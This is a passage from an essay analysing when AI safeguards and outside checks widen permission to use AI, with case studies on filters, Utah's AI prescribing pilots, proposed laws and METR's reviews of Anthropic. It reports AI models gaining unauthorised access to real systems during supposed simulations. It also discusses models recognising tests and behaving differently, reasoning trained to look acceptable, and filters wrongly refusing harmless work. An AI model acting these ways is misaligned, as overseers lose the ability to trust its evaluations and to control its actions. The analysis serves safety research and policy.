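A filter can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and making it stricter usually lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, tested Astra and its predecessor with their biology safeguards on. The first two rows of the table show its results, and the last row shows OpenAI's own test of the model without the separate filters.

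| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, with safeguards | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed, with safeguards | 99% | 95.3% |
| Harmless biology requests the model itself didn't wrongly refuse | 98.9% | 97.8% |

In SecureBio's test, the stricter safeguards raised wrongful refusals from 1% to 4.7%. This increase matters because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose people send a million harmless biology requests and 1,000 harmful ones. At the test's rates, the stricter safeguards would stop 167 more harmful requests and refuse 37,000 more harmless ones, or about 220 for each additional harmful request stopped. Ordinary questions are probably easier to judge than SecureBio's, so the real ratio may be lower. Whether the stricter safeguards are worthwhile depends on how much damage the 167 harmful requests could do, and in biology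 that could be enormous.

Astra's refusals increased mainly in the areas where the framework required more protection. Across a broader set of sensitive subjects, OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models and handled harmful ones more safely. A virologist may therefore find Astra less useful than earlier models, while a novelist may notice an improvement.

Security professionals have the same problem, because defending a system often involves attacking it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found that the leading models often refused their requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that Astra's safeguards can interrupt work unrelated to security, especially long tasks that an agent carries out alone. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the problem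 and continue, but if a company has built Astra into its own software, the task stops. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wants.

Filters also use computing power. OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on one part of its automated search for jailbreaks, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The estimate counts only the computing used by the model under attack, not by the models attacking it. Monitoring Astra in daily use may cost much more, because every task adds to the total. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as a "significant compute cost" but doesn't give a figure.

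In the formula, searching for jailbreaks is part of the fixed cost *K*. Monitoring and wrongful refusals are part of *t* because they reduce the value of each use. A small increase in *t* can matter a great deal to a company with hundreds of millions of users, while *K* hardly matters.

### Wider access for people who accept identity checks

A filter works only from the text of a request, and a defender and a criminal may send the same text. For example, a bank checking whether it needs an urgent repair and someone planning to rob it might both ask for code that exploits a known flaw. Improving the filter won't fully solve this, because the text often doesn't show the sender's purpose, so it helps more to know who sent it.

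OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved users two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests, though the model may still refuse some requests. Daybreak Red provides special models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less. The table shows how many tasks the general models completed in OpenAI's tests, with and without Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Blue |
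|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

More dangerous requests need the higher level. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on subjects such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests by default and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available through Red, completed 95.0%. Most of that gain comes from the model's different training, so removing the filters alone would have made almost no difference on this test.

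In return, users accept identity checks, monitoring, limits on what they may do and legal declarations about their work. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, which make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme in which companies can use the models on a client's behalf but can't give the client access. A similar programme lets approved biology organisations do some research that the filters would otherwise block.

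Daybreak is probably the clearest example of the permission argument in advanced AI. It constrains the user and leaves the model's abilities intact, so *t* is close to zero for the work that Daybreak allows, and it permits many useful tasks. The constraint also applies only where the permission is new, as the hypothetical lender would have preferred, so ordinary users don't have to buy a security key.

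OpenAI installed the filters that Daybreak removes, so a defender who passes the checks is partly recovering what the company took away. The filters have a good reason to exist, since without them criminals would have the same abilities. But the right baseline for measuring what a defender gains may be an older or less protected model that never refused.

Approval depends on more than trustworthiness. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, their intended use, the risks, and whether they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion favours established firms over an equally honest student with less to offer. OpenAI is also taking steps to restrict access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions, where honest applicants may have no way to prove their honesty.

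### Utah's staged permission for AI prescribing

A sector regulator can also grant permission in stages. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Prescribing normally requires a licensed professional, so the system would not be allowed to prescribe at all without special permission.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set a rule aside for one company for a limited time when this serves the public interest. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the industry must also sign, and only the legislature or that agency can change the rule for everyone.

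Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the Nolla pilot lasts one year and that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Bruce (2026) describes three stages of supervision in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| 1st to 100th | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
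| 101st to 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| Beyond the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

In the first stage, a physician can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the second, some patients may use the wrong cream for a while before anyone notices. In the third, most mistakes could go unnoticed unless a patient complains, so the state is relying heavily on the record from the first 500.

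That record can't rule out rare mistakes. If physicians found no mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could be as high as 0.6%. This seems good enough for acne creams, where a mistake usually means irritated skin or wasted money, but it wouldn't be for a drug that kills people at the wrong dose. The FAA demanded a far longer record from twin-engine aircraft because it was guarding against much rarer and worse failures.

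The stages also make the constraint affordable, because they turn most of a cost that would grow with every patient into a fixed one. Nolla's subscriptions start at $4.99 a month. If a physician's review cost $10, reviewing every patient would use up about the first two months of each subscription at that price. Reviewing only the first 500 would cost $5,000, or 10 cents per patient if the company goes on to treat 50,000 people.

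An earlier pilot suggests that this kind of supervision can help a system keep its permission to operate, as well as get it. Since January 2026, Utah has had an agreement with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for common medicines. Physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% at random after that, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Utah's medical board strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. The state would have found it much harder to defend a system that was already operating without that review.

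The department describes each agreement as a controlled test of whether a company can use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". The agreement with Doctronic, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), runs for 12 months and is explicitly not an endorsement. Critics think the approach is too permissive. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls it a flawed regulatory playbook and warns that refills may be a bigger step than they seem.

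### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits

All of these gatekeepers wanted AI systems to be constrained, but the US Department of Defense wanted fewer constraints. Anthropic sought assurances that the department wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from its contracts.

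Two courts have reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

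The government has some reason to worry, because a military that depends on a model wants to know that the supplier can't switch it off or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon wanted assurance that nobody else could block its use of the model. But a developer's ability to monitor and restrict its model reassures many other gatekeepers. OpenAI's monitor, which can stop Astra partway through a task, might reassure a bank but be unacceptable in a weapons system.

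The break-even formula can handle this if we count losses as well as gains:

*N*₁ = *N*₀ + uses gained − uses lost.

Suppose a developer has 100 equally valuable contracts and promises never to let its model select military targets. Because of the promise, it gains eight contracts with cautious hospitals but loses 12 with a defence ministry. The developer now has 96 contracts and has also paid for the constraint. A constraint therefore widens permission only among gatekeepers who want it, and a developer has to know who they are before it can tell whether its total number of contracts will rise.

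Anthropic may not have lost overall. In November, while the designation stood, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so investors evidently didn't think that losing the Pentagon as a customer was fatal. This doesn't mean that the limits attracted them. Anthropic was one of the most successful AI companies in the world, and investors might have paid even more for its shares if it had had defence contracts. No public figures show how many customers chose Anthropic because of its stand.

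A developer could also keep a limit because it thinks the forbidden use is wrong, even though the limit loses it money. That is a good reason, but the limit is then an ordinary alignment tax.

### Bills that would give the government a veto

Congress may soon add a regulator with much broader powers over AI releases. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would place the regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the proposals is law, and they would not override stronger state rules.

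| Proposal | Power over release | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Evaluations by the new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

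The MONITOR Act would change the first premise most. At present, developers decide for themselves whether to hold a model back, and companies need outside permission only for certain uses, such as prescribing. Under the act, the government would withhold permission for every advanced model until its developer supplied enough assurance. The FRONTIER Act would still allow release by default, so a developer might learn only after building its model that the government objected.

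All three would affect the second premise, because the developer would no longer have the final say on whether its evidence was good enough. How much this helps depends on whether the regulator explains what it wants. Lenders spent years testing for discrimination without knowing how large a gap was acceptable, and a law that lets a regulator block models without setting standards could put AI developers in the same position.

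An approval requirement would make the third premise, about cost, much easier to satisfy, because an unapproved model would earn nothing. It would also remove much of the competitive penalty for adding safeguards, since American rivals would face the same requirement. A developer whose filters reduce its model's value by 5% would no longer lose customers to an American competitor that skipped them. The SAFE AI Act would add liability, which would make an unconstrained model less profitable even if the government never blocked it.

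But developers can already release most of these models without anyone's approval. As with the FAA's 2007 rule, then, legislators can't count permission to release a model as a benefit of the bills, and have to justify the bills by the harm they would prevent.

None of them would guarantee the fourth premise either, which is that the assurance tracks real trustworthiness. Evaluators inside a company might see problems that a published report leaves out, but an approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. They would barely affect the fifth premise, because a regulator's check for danger doesn't test whether people will be better off for using the model.

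Amodei wants similar legislation, including mandatory testing and evaluators with the same access as employees. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators from organisations including METR and SecureBio. Amodei would also block companies from training or deploying models past certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers such pauses to limits on computing power because they reward companies for making their models safer. He may well be sincere, but Leland's warning about professional standards applies here too, because a company that has already paid for a safeguard has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it as well.

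Any new check on releases would also take time to set up. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would still be deciding for themselves what to release until the middle of 2028.

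## Whether passing the checks shows safety, and whether wider use is good

OpenAI's safeguards led to Astra's release, and Upstart's testing helped it get a letter from the CFPB. In both cases a gatekeeper accepted the evidence and gave permission, which is all a developer needs. Whether anyone else benefits depends on whether the last two premises of the permission argument are true, that the assurance tracks real trustworthiness and that the added use is good on balance.

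### How a check loses its meaning

Passing a check is evidence of safety only if unsafe systems usually fail it. Suppose 80 of 100 systems are safe, and a check passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Then 76 safe systems and 2 unsafe ones pass, so a system that passes is 97% likely to be safe.

Now suppose the gatekeeper announces that any system that passes may go on sale. Developers study the check and fix whatever it measures, and before long 80% of the unsafe systems pass too. A system that passes is now only 83% likely to be safe, and the gatekeeper would have been right 80% of the time by approving everything. In general,

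odds of safety after a pass = odds before × (share of safe systems that pass ÷ share of unsafe systems that pass).

The ratio in brackets was 9.5 before anyone had a reason to study the check, and about 1.2 afterwards.

An unsafe system can pass the checks without anyone cheating. If it has a 10% chance of passing each time, and its developer makes a small change after every failure and tries again, it has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts. A developer who can choose among several checkers has a similar advantage. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

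A check remains reliable under pressure to pass it when being safe is the easiest way to pass. Airlines worked hard to lower their engine shutdown rates because the FAA's permission depended on them, and the obvious way to do that was to have fewer engines stop. But a lender that can satisfy an examiner with a persuasive memo has an easier way to pass than being fair.

### Triple-A mortgage securities

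US mortgage ratings before 2008 are probably the best-documented case of a check that opened up a market and then failed. A bank would pool several thousand home loans and sell investors claims on the borrowers' payments. Holders of the senior securities were paid first, so they would lose money only if defaults wiped out the investors ranked below them. Rating agencies such as Moody's gave triple-A, their highest grade, to securities they considered almost certain to pay.

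A security's credit rating largely determined who could buy it. Many pension funds, insurers and money market funds could hold only highly rated securities. Under US rules from 2001, a bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it kept, but only $1.60 if it held triple-A securities backed by such loans. *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (Partnoy, 1999), published almost a decade before the crash, calls a rating with this legal effect a regulatory licence. It argues that an issuer will pay for the licence even if the rating contains no new information, because regulated investors can't buy without it. An agency can therefore stay profitable while its ratings get worse.

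*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by the commission that investigated the crash for the US government, states that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector US companies had that grade in early 2010. In 2006, Moody's gave it to 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of the securities it had rated triple-A that year.

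They failed together because the loans weren't independent. Suppose a senior security loses money only if more than 20 of its 100 loans default, and each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the loans are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,200. But suppose house prices affect every borrower. Nine times out of ten prices rise and 6% of loans default, and one time in ten prices fall and 46% default. The average default rate is still 10%, yet the chance of a loss is now about 1 in 10. An investor who buys a hundred different securities gets little protection, because falling prices hit all of them at once.

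The agencies' models gave little weight to a national fall in house prices. Moody's had no model designed for subprime securities until late 2006, when it had already rated nearly 19,000 of them. The commission also blamed pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings, and the agencies' competition for market share.

Some of this was honest error, since Americans hadn't seen a large national fall in house prices since the 1930s. The conflict of interest can't fully explain it either, because companies also paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and those ratings held up much better. Moody's had default records for company bonds going back to 1920, and the companies were in many different businesses. Letting the applicant pay seems to do the most damage where there is little experience to check the verdict against, as with a new AI model.

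In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to take credit ratings out of their rules. Investors could still read the ratings, but a good rating became much less useful for getting regulatory permission.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers can tune an AI model to its tests, much as banks tuned mortgage pools to the rating agencies' models. A capable AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently during the test.

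Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of difficult situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers will see it misbehave 1% of the time. Running a hundred times as many tests would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be about 1% rather than 10%.

In March, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic lists the same problem among the limitations of its August risk report and concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

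During a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be better behaved or just better at spotting a test, and we can't tell which from the lower attack rate.

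Watching a model at work avoids this difficulty, because a gatekeeper cares about real tasks. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits that try to expose bad behaviour. Developers typically monitor one AI agent with another, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the watching agent reads the other's reasoning as well as its actions. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected.

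Developers can also damage this check by rewarding a model during training for how its written reasoning looks, since the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to Anthropic's disclosure that it had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot".

Even tests that models could not recognise as tests would miss rare failures. If a model goes badly wrong on one input in a million, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the problem, but a model that handles a million tasks a day will fail about once a day. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) thinks that misbehaviour on a tiny minority of inputs could by itself make an existential catastrophe more than 10% likely. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in reply, expects most of the risk to come from systems that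 consistently have large unintended goals, which ordinary testing is more likely to find.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic concluded in its August report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment, published in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence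 suggested.

The favourable verdict gives little support to the fourth premise. If a model is judged safe because it can't do much damage, the verdict doesn't show whether the safeguards work. This reason for thinking a model safe also weakens as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

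METR has also had trouble finding the models' limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on what the model could do. METR did think that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

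METR's position is better than Moody's was in some ways. METR (2026) says it did its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, concluding in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support the company's claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026).

But METR depends on developers for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. Anthropic could edit the summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation and could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions there and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping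 other developers, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

METR's verdicts aren't yet a regulatory licence in Partnoy's sense. If a law required an outside evaluator's approval before release, developers would have the same motive banks had to press for a favourable answer or look for a more lenient evaluator. Such a law would need to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators.

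A check at release may also come too late. Anthropic's report treats a catastrophe from outside use of a misaligned model as unlikely compared with one from the company's internal use, which starts before release. METR (2026) thinks periodically assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than examining one model at release.

### Why a lender's record is better evidence

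A lender learns more about its credit model from ten thousand past loans than a developer learns about the dangers of a frontier AI model from ten thousand test answers.

| | Consumer loans | AI that could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| How soon failures appear | Usually within months, as missed payments | Perhaps only when the model has a chance to do harm that no test offered |
| Independent cases | Thousands of borrowers, though a recession hits many at once | Few, because copies of a model share its flaws |
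| Size of the loss | Roughly the amount lent, and the lender can stop lending | Possibly unlimited and permanent |
| Adapting to the test | The lender can tune the model, but the model can't recognise a test | The developer can tune the model, and the model may recognise a test |

Lenders notice defaults quickly because defaults cost them money, but AI failures can go unnoticed even when they leave written records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems in January, during what it had been told was a simulation. Anthropic found out in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant ones, and staff came across them only while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found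 nothing else as serious. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, also describes an eleven-month gap in the company's misuse filters.

The number of independent cases matters more than the total. If any two cases have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* cases carry about as much information about the average as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 100,000 cases are worth about 100. A million conversations with one AI model may therefore say little about a flaw that appears only in circumstances none of them included. Mistakes in the testing can have a common cause too. Anthropic had found three similar break-ins in July, and all four happened in tests built by the same partner, because of a misconfiguration that connected the model to the internet.

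The comparison makes lending look better than it should in one respect, because a record that leaves out rejected applicants is better evidence about losses than about fairness. These advantages also depend on the features of the use, whatever the industry. Mortgage securities were built from loans but had few of these advantages, since one fall in house prices could hit them all.

### Everyday AI uses that resemble lending

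Many AI uses today have the same features as consumer lending. Suppose a company uses a model to sort 10,000 customer emails a day. Mistakes show up within days, each affects one customer, and an employee can fix them by forwarding the email to the right person. If staff check a random 500 emails and find 10 mistakes, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 4%. The model can't behave differently on the checked emails, because staff choose them after it has sorted them. Utah's acne pilot is similar, because physicians review real prescriptions and the condition is rarely dangerous.

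The fourth premise can hold about as well for uses like these as for a personal loan, and sometimes better. It would be a mistake to refuse an email sorter because some future system might cause a catastrophe.

Good results from sorting emails should not count as permission for other uses. The same general-purpose model might write the company's software or run its network, where mistakes are harder to see and undo. An update can also change the model in every office on the same day, which turns separate small risks into a shared one. Granting permission separately for each kind of use avoids much of this problem, but a general release covers both sorting emails and running a network. Anthropic's risk report partly addresses this by assessing reversible and irreversible threats separately.

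### When safer systems get more use

Even if every check worked, wider use could do more harm than good. Suppose people use a system 10,000 times a year, and each use has a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. They should expect two accidents a year. A new safeguard halves the risk of each use, and gatekeepers respond by permitting three times as many uses. Now 30,000 uses, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, produce three accidents. Each use is twice as safe, and expected harm has risen by half. Total harm rises whenever

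growth in use × remaining share of the risk > 1,

which here is 3 × ½, or 1.5.

Wider use can be good overall even though it causes more accidents, because it triples the total benefit, from $1 million to $3 million if each use is worth $100. Society is better off only if an accident costs less than $2 million. But a developer that pays only a tenth of each accident's cost will prefer the wider use until accidents cost $20 million. Between those figures, the developer gains, but everyone else loses more than the developer gains.

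The effect of wider use also depends on what it replaces. Engine shutdown rates on twin-engine airliners fell to about a fifth of what the FAA first allowed for two-hour diversions. But extended flights rose at least thirtyfold, so the total number of shutdowns on those flights may have risen sixfold. Many of the passengers, though, would have crossed the ocean anyway in aircraft with three or four engines, which also have engine failures. If an AI system replaces a more dangerous way of doing the same job, wider use can reduce total harm.

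The possibility of a catastrophe changes this calculation. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, 100,000 uses have about a 10% chance in total. Halving the risk per use while tripling the number of uses raises the total to about 14%. If the catastrophe permanently deprives everyone of later benefits, there may be none to offset it.

The figures so far assume that people use the system as carefully as before. *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (Peltzman, 1975) gives a reason to doubt this. Engineering studies had implied that US road deaths would be 20% higher without the legally required safety devices, but Peltzman found that drivers' responses had offset virtually all of the benefit. He also found some evidence that the devices saved people inside cars at the expense of pedestrians.

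Later tests have given mixed results. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated, with no significant sign that belts made people drive carelessly. But *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that drivers with airbags and antilock brakes seemed to trade the extra safety for faster trips. Drivers seem rarely to offset all of a device's safety benefit, and whether they offset part of it depends on the device.

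Hedlund's review *Risky business* (2000) suggests that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure by taking more risks if they notice it, if it affects them, if they have a reason to behave differently, and if nobody tightly controls what they do. AI safeguards often meet these conditions. Developers advertise them, and a busy employee saves time by no longer reading everything an agent writes. Utah deliberately relaxes supervision as its pilots build up a record. That is sensible if the record justifies it, but Utah is then using some of the added safety to make prescriptions cheaper rather than to reduce mistakes.

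### Whether safety work can bring danger forward

Some people in AI safety take this reasoning further and worry that safety research could increase the risk of catastrophe. A developer willing to accept up to a 5% chance of catastrophe, for example, might hold back a system it considers too dangerous, then release it once the research lowers the risk to 5%.

| Safety work | Chance of catastrophe if released | Developer's decision | Resulting risk |
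|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 10% | Holds the system back | None from release |
| Some | 4% | Releases it | 4% |
| A lot | 0.1% | Releases it | 0.1% |

Going from a little safety work to some makes the system safer and the world more dangerous. For this to happen in practice, several things have to be true:

- The developer would really have held the less safe system back.
- It accepts more risk than society should, because most of the harm would fall on others or because it underestimates the danger.
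- The problem is hard enough that the extra research leaves a serious risk.
- Smaller failures don't give enough warning. If harm grows gradually as systems get less safe, every improvement helps more directly, and people can see problems before they become catastrophic.
- The research adds to or speeds up what companies would have done anyway.

OpenAI's delay of Astra and Anthropic's pause are evidence that developers sometimes hold models back until safeguards improve. But OpenAI waited only 27 days after its first warning, which isn't much evidence that a company would wait for years. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, thinks it naive to expect labs to slow down when they can't align their models, because there is too much money in releasing them. Halberstadt expects labs to use "cheap tricks that appear to work" but fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. If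 so, withholding good safety research wouldn't prevent the release and would leave the released system less safe.

It is easier to believe that developers accept too much risk. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. A company under that much pressure probably accepts risks that society wouldn't, which supports part of the objection. But it is also less likely to hold anything back for lack of safety research, which weakens another part.

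The break-ins of 2026 count against the idea that failures give no warning, since they were serious enough to notice and small enough to survive. They don't show whether stronger systems would also give warning. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Halberstadt doesn't expect today's methods to carry over to superintelligence, but hopes they will keep AI safe enough for long enough that it can help solve the problem.

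The objection therefore seems strongest against safety work that makes a system look much safer than it is, or that only just satisfies a reckless developer, but it is a weak reason to stop safety research in general. In the table's example, a regulator that refused any release with more than a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would block the middle case, so the extra research would be harmless even when it wasn't enough.

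### Three meanings of the tax

The same worry appears in a comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax*, which separates three things people might mean by the tax. (Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.)

- **The gap between the nearest designs.** How much harder is it to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one?
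- **The expected cost of requiring safety.** How much harder is transformative AI likely to be if it must be safe than if it may be either safe or dangerous?
- **The average cost of alignment work.** How much does effort on alignment take away from AI's capability or usefulness?

The average cost can be negative while the other two stay positive. Suppose the nearest dangerous system is eight years away and the nearest safe one is eleven. Alignment researchers discover a technique that makes models more useful and brings both systems two years closer. The average cost is negative because the technique makes models more useful, but the safe system is still three years further away than the dangerous one, and the world has two fewer years to prepare. The commenter therefore thought the essay was far too quick to treat a negative average cost as good news.

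The essay's reply accepts that a negative average doesn't necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It doesn't welcome every capability gain from alignment research. It expresses hope that developers will adopt techniques that inherently improve both safety and capability, instead of methods that bring similar capability gains without the safety. In the example, such a technique might bring the safe system to seven years while leaving the dangerous one at eight.

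That would answer the comment only if developers can't separate the useful part from the safe part. With RLHF they can, by leaving out the harmlessness data. Wider permission, by contrast, wouldn't change how long either system takes to build. It could give a developer a reason to spend three more years on the safe one, as long as the gatekeeper's checks can distinguish the two and the developer can't profit from using the dangerous one privately.
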